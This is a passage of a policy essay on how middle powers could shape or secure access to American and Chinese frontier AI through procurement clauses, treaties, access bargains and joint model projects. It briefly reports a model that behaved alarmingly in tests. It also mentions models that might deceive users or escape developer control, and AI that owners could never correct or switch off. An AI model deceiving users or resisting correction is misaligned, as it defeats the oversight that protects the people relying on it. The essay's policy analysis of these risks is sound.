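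The Brookings plan mainly aims to help middle powers build industrial AI, and it sets no safety conditions for frontier developers. Governments could add conditions by using the same clauses in every country's public contracts for general-purpose models. These clauses might require independent test results for the version being bought and prompt notice of serious incidents. A developer could refuse and still sell to private customers, so this would be milder than a market-access rule, but also weaker unless banks and other regulated firms began to ask for the same documents.

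World Trade Organization rules on public procurement limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, though they allow exceptions for security. A condition that any company can meet would be easier to defend than a preference for European or Japanese companies. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would let public buyers consider factors other than price, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many purchases.

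Past joint projects have had mixed results. Airbus became a successful aircraft maker because one company was responsible for delivering a product and had launch customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European plan to link cloud services, had a standards association, little capital and no single product, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Common safety clauses would require far less money than an aircraft, but governments would face the same temptation to announce a principle and let each ministry buy as before.

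### A treaty with a threshold

The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence, written by people with links to the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI. Under the plan, middle powers would start without the United States and China, then press both to join a system of checks that would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

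The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. This threshold is a sensible answer to the fear of going first. In the game, a state that adopts the rule alone loses 4. If the rule applied only after three states had signed, early signatories would lose nothing while they waited. The Paris climate agreement similarly took effect only after at least 55 countries with at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had joined.

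Rich countries alone would struggle to meet the two conditions. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. The EU and India could just about reach both thresholds by themselves, with roughly 21% of GDP and 23% of the population. Without India, the rich group would need several very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Whether the treaty took effect would therefore depend on the states that care least about superintelligence.

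A threshold doesn't stop free riding, so the draft adds penalties for staying out. Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and control exports of AI hardware and software to them. If a country continued forbidden research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and let members claim a right of self-defence.

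A promise by members not to build superintelligence at home, with inspections to check it, wouldn't be confrontation. The import restrictions are a borderline case. They resemble a market-access rule, but an American developer couldn't satisfy them by changing its model, because its government would have to join the treaty. The export controls are clearly confrontational, because they aim to hold back another state's AI programme against its will. They would start as soon as the treaty took effect, long before any embargo or use of force.

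The paper accepts that these are drastic measures. It argues that a country that automates AI research could gain a permanent lead over all others, and that a middle power that does nothing is relying on the winning superpower's restraint to stay independent. If superintelligence is as close and as dangerous as the paper claims, the harm from retaliation looks small beside the alternative. But the paper also acknowledges that economic pressure may fail once a superpower thinks victory is within reach, which is when the treaty would matter most. Governments that doubt the danger won't risk retaliation early, and if they are convinced later, the pressure may no longer work.

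The costs would also fall unevenly. Export controls would cost ASML in the Netherlands and memory-chip makers in South Korea sales, while a member that exports coffee or clothing would give up little. The chip-supply states would need compensation from the others, and Washington or Beijing would approach them first with a better offer.

Middle powers could adopt the threshold without the penalties by agreeing on a common testing rule for models sold in their markets that takes effect only when enough of them have passed it into law. Two thresholds would still be useful, but a better measure would be the members' share of developers' foreign sales, since that determines whether a developer would rather comply or leave. A government could then pass the law without facing retaliation alone, and its citizens would know which other countries were delaying the rule.

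## Should middle powers shape development or secure access?

In February 2026, Leicht argued that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He was addressing AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and policy groups concerned mainly with catastrophic risks. He wanted advocates in middle powers to help their own countries cope with AI built elsewhere.

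His four main claims were that foreign regulation of technology worked only while few politicians noticed it, that enforcement will stop once it becomes costly, that attempting such regulation damages safety advocates' standing, and that middle powers have better uses for their scarce leverage. Events since February support some of these claims more than others.

### Can regulation survive political attention?

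Leicht thinks a law that uses a consumer market to change how foreign companies behave works best the first time. Mid-level officials negotiate it quietly, companies build their procedures around it, and by the time politicians object, it is hard to undo. He cites the GDPR as a success. Later laws meet opposition sooner, before companies have adapted. Heads of government are now paying attention to AI, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules for American developers.

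Political attention has grown. ChinaTalk's August interview with Leicht, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, describes the issue's prominence as very different from six months earlier. Britain fits his account well, since its governing party promised binding rules in opposition but now argues against a domestic law.

But public attention has also helped governments. Canada got concessions from OpenAI because voters were angry about a shooting, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok while its images were in the news. The EU kept the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models when it amended the law, despite scrutiny from Washington. Leicht's claim therefore holds better for passing new laws than for enforcing existing ones or demanding a specific fix after a scandal.

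### Will enforcement yield when it hurts?

Leicht called the Code of Practice's safety chapter a very effective way to implement the AI Act. But he expected that if a requirement became a real burden, the developer would enlist the US government and use its own economic weight to escape it.

The European Commission has so far only questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it hasn't reached the point at which Leicht predicted a retreat. Its fines on Google and X under other laws suggest it can withstand American threats, at least when only money is at stake. An order to keep a new model out of Europe until the developer had better contained its agents would be a much harder test.

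### Has the attempt harmed safety advocates?

Leicht describes two kinds of harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and advocates make treaties harder to obtain when they announce that they want foreign laws to constrain American companies. In middle powers, advocates ask their governments to use bargaining power for benefits that go mostly to other countries. Ministers then stop listening to them on economic and security policy, where their knowledge of AI would be useful.

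The first harm looks smaller now that a leading American developer is urging caution too. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In March, Leicht had written on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that pausing AI was "bad policy and worse politics". In September, Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, couldn't keep up with AI's progress.

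Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown. But *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that people in Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical rather than dismissive, much like their American counterparts. A middle power that raises the subject would probably find some people in both countries willing to discuss it.

Anthropic's delay also supports Leicht in one respect, because the company chose it itself and no foreign government is publicly known to have asked for it. The delay may achieve little, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

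There is less evidence about the second harm. The leaders of more than 20 countries backed a call for binding controls in September, so they evidently didn't expect it to do them much harm at home. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety organisations have lost influence with ministers, and Leicht relies largely on his own knowledge of the people involved.

### What would an access bargain look like?

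Leicht would rather advocates work on defences against misuse, because criminals may target rich countries whose governments are unprepared. He also worries about economic decline. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, the US government can tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a middle power can do very little. Leicht and Ball add that governments need contracts, technical arrangements and institutions to secure their access to imported AI.

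Leicht proposed a division of labour in a June interview with Reed (2026), a week after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The United States would build frontier models, while its allies supplied components, advanced manufacturing and data centres. An AI system may design a drug, but somebody still has to test it and build the factory. A country that controls one of those later steps has something to trade for access.

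Data centres offer the simplest bargain. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment, the most important factor in a data centre's returns is how soon it starts operating. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, while energy prices and tax breaks matter less. A government could therefore offer quick permits and an early grid connection in exchange for access to frontier models on the same terms as American customers.

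But an American company would have to obey an order from Washington wherever its servers were, so such a contract couldn't have kept Anthropic's models available in June. In May, Leicht had predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Washington had already intervened, citing limited computing power and security, when Anthropic planned to give more customers its Mythos model.

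The June order supports Leicht's view that access is precarious, but it also weakens the case for his remedy. In *The Moonshot* (2026), written within days of the order, he said that American officials hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies, and concluded that no economic interdependence "truly binds this sort of administration". If so, securing access depends on American restraint about as much as regulating developers does. He still considers access deals the best realistic option.

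Some critics think these bargains would make matters worse. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls closer integration with American developers "a recipe for further capture". In her view, Europe would give permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to companies it already depends on too much. Chatham House adds that a country that aligns with a superpower may have to adopt that superpower's standards and regulations. A government could therefore give up its own AI rules in exchange for access. Caffarra's objection is strongest for countries that can offer only land and electricity. If a country supplies something the United States can't easily replace, the dependence is at least mutual.

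### What do defenders of safety rules reply?

Schwab and colleagues compared Leicht's sceptical argument with the rules governments have written. They found that most middle powers have "already made the pivot" he recommends, because most of their rules cover how AI is used. His criticism of regulation therefore applies mainly to the EU and, to a lesser extent, South Korea.

Schwab and colleagues also argue that countries can close many gaps in their laws without waiting for a global agreement. A parliament could, for example, give its AI institute the power to act on its findings, which only the EU's has now, or require an existing regulator to respond to them. Sometimes an existing law lacks only one part. Dubai's international financial centre restricted some commercial uses of AI in 2023, and in 2026 it added the certification scheme that those restrictions relied on.

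A country that can't compel a developer to act could also send its records of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which has that power. Schwab and colleagues found no organization responsible for combining incident reports from different developers, so nobody may notice when the same failure appears in several companies' models. One middle power could set up such an organization for the others at little cost.

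These proposals show what a country could legally do by itself, but they don't address Leicht's objection, which is mostly political. A Canadian law that let Canada's institute block a model would still face American pressure. Combining incident reports would provoke much less resistance, so it is the easier place to start.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey object to access as a goal. Europe needed Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in its software, but the same model behaved alarmingly in tests. Whether a model is honest, or admits what it doesn't know, depends largely on what its developer rewards during training. A country that only buys the finished model has no say in that. Better defences would help protect it from criminals who misuse AI, but would help much less against a model that deceives its users or escapes its developer's control.

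This is the best reason not to settle for access. Leicht could reply that wanting a say in training doesn't give middle powers one. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle powers gain that say by building frontier models together.

### Forethought's two-stage plan

The research organisation Forethought has proposed a plan to combine access with an unusual kind of influence. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could make the United States so rich and militarily strong that other countries no longer mattered to it. In the plan's first stage, middle powers would use their importance to the American contest with China to keep access to frontier AI, asking for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

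Some of the methods are ordinary, such as hosting data centres, using AI widely and investing in developers. But Forethought thinks middle powers also need an alternative to the United States, and only China could provide one. If Washington refused access, middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Much later, they might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promises. Using a kill switch would be confrontation even if the United States had agreed to its installation.

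In the second stage, middle powers would demand that superintelligent systems refuse to help the United States or China attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought's optimistic argument is that the United States would lose little by agreeing, because it could still grow richer and protect itself. In return, other countries would cooperate with it economically and not attack its data centres.

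Forethought acknowledges that a promise of this kind would be worthless if a later president could retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. To make the promise binding, the United States would have to permanently hand some of its military and political power to AI. That would also be dangerous if the system's training had gone wrong, because its owners could never correct it.

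It is easier to defend a more modest approach, in which middle powers ask to see the documents that set out how AI used by the US government should behave, and press for military systems that obey international law. Forethought advises them to start now, because they will have less to bargain with as the United States pulls ahead. These demands wouldn't require anyone to give up control of an AI system, and they would give other states some warning of how such systems might treat them.

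### Could middle powers build a frontier model together?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, argues that middle powers face a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". Suppliers of foreign models can restrict service, take their customers' data or keep the best versions for themselves, but countries that avoid foreign models fall behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models reduce the dependence but lag behind the most advanced models, and national companies duplicate each other's work. The paper therefore proposes a partnership that would pool computing power, data and researchers.

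Talent is the middle powers' strongest asset. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, although some now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave. Computing power is a bigger obstacle. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the clusters the blueprint counted, compared with nearly 1.1 million in the United States.

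Distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on one model, could let countries pool their existing chips, though it doesn't give them any more. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who support a partnership, caution that developers haven't yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models.

Leicht estimates in *The Moonshot* that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years, though he acknowledges that his figures are rough.

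| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to maintain public and industrial support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing companies' teams and technology | 25 |
| Supercomputers and rented computing for the first phase | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to American coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

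The blueprint's figures are far lower because they cover only one training run and one computing cluster. It projects that in 2028 the leading run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also needs years of experiments, several generations of models and enough computing power for its own AI agents to do research. Five planned European gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would together provide about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's estimate. Even if the project needed only half of what he estimates, it would cost far more than any middle power has committed.

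*Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) reports that Europe has begun to spend more on its own AI and that the June cut-off strengthened the case for doing so. A month later, Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), chose ten European teams for a €125 million competition to create developers that could rival American and Chinese ones over the coming decade. It may find good ideas, but its budget is thousands of times smaller than Leicht's figure.

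American opposition might be a bigger obstacle than money. The project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would restrict the machines and materials that American chip companies need if the United States blocked chip sales to the project. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales. Publishing the finished model openly would cause another dispute. Leicht said in an interview for 80,000 Hours that American developers would then have only about four months to sell an exclusive model before a free one undercut it.

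He doesn't expect the project to happen, and he opposes a cheaper version that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that a slightly weaker model won't protect anybody if the United States withholds its best ones, and that countries can import better models if it doesn't. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that such a high bar could become an argument for doing nothing.

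Leicht's dilemma leaves out temporary cut-offs such as the one in June. A hospital that lost its American model for three weeks would benefit from a backup, even one that was six months behind. Abecassis and colleagues also expect a partnership to be useful even if it doesn't reach the frontier, because it would train specialists and help governments understand the technology. Those benefits may justify a smaller project, but not a $500 billion one.

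A joint model would give its members control over one developer, but it wouldn't directly make American or Chinese models safer. It could influence them by attracting researchers who want to work more carefully or by showing customers that a more reliable product is possible. It could also add another competitor to the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that joint ownership doesn't guarantee a safer approach, so members would have to write safety requirements into the project from the start.

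### Which levers keep their value?

The best strategy depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios, based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is. This premium is the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

According to the Carnegie paper, supply-chain chokepoints are valuable in almost every future and are likely to matter most where AI threatens middle powers most. The other entries in the table are inferences from the two variables.

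| Scenario | Market-access rules | Testing capacity | Supply-chain positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World (fast progress, large gap) | Weak, because the best models may never go on sale abroad | Valuable, but needs the developer's consent | Most valuable |
| Tiered Access (slow progress, large gap) | Useful for models still on sale, but costly if a developer leaves | Could help a country qualify for better access | Very valuable |
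| Transform or Die (fast progress, small gap) | Cheap to enforce, but soon out of date | Valuable, because officials can test open models themselves | Useful, mainly for industry |
| Adopt for Advantage (slow progress, small gap) | Most practical, because customers have alternatives | Useful for choosing products | Least valuable |

When the gap between frontier and open-weight models is small, a country with market-access rules loses little if a developer leaves, because its companies can switch to something nearly as good. But open-weight models then have many of the same dangerous abilities, and the rules don't reach everyone who downloads them. When the gap is large, the rules cover more of the danger, but the country loses more if the developer leaves.

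The cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute point to fast progress and a moderate gap. If American restrictions tightened, the world could quickly move towards the first scenario. AI may also widen the gap between middle powers and great powers, according to RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A middle power therefore has reason to secure its supply-chain positions early, even if it never uses them as a threat.

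### Can a country pursue several strategies at once?

The strategies conflict most over chokepoints. The Dutch government could use ASML's machines to bargain for access to American models, to protect chip supplies for a joint project or to demand limits on superintelligence. It probably can't do all three, because such leverage may work only once. The best use seems to be holding it in reserve in case the United States cuts off access. The Dutch could then offer to ship the machines once access is restored, which is a clear demand that Washington can meet in a day. A demand to change how companies train models is harder to define and to check, and it would look far more like an attack on the American AI industry.

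Shaping development and securing access also conflict because access depends partly on a country's reputation as a partner. Forethought wants middle powers to support American foreign policy while keeping open the option of supplying China. The more believable that option becomes, the less willing Washington will be to share its most sensitive models. Joining a project to build a rival frontier model could have the same effect, which is partly why Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably take part.

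Market-access rules compete less directly with these strategies, because a government can enforce them without using its chip supplies as leverage. The rules could still provoke retaliation, and the government would then need its other leverage to defend them. A country with valuable exports to the United States and no leverage over the chip supply chain has good reason to start by requesting information.

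Testing capacity supports nearly every strategy. Buyers can use it to judge whether a model is worth paying for, and regulators can use it to gather evidence for a specific demand. In a joint project, the specialists who do this testing could also check the members' own models. Resilience work is also useful whichever country builds the best model. Leicht himself thinks that a middle power in a strong enough position might one day influence development again.

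An access contract could also include safety conditions. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht opposes purchasing rules that favour domestic suppliers, but distinguishes them from rules that require evidence from any supplier, wherever it built its model. A government that offers a fast grid connection could ask for independent test results, prompt notice of serious incidents and a warning before the company withdraws a model. A developer that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by waiting a year for electricity might well agree.
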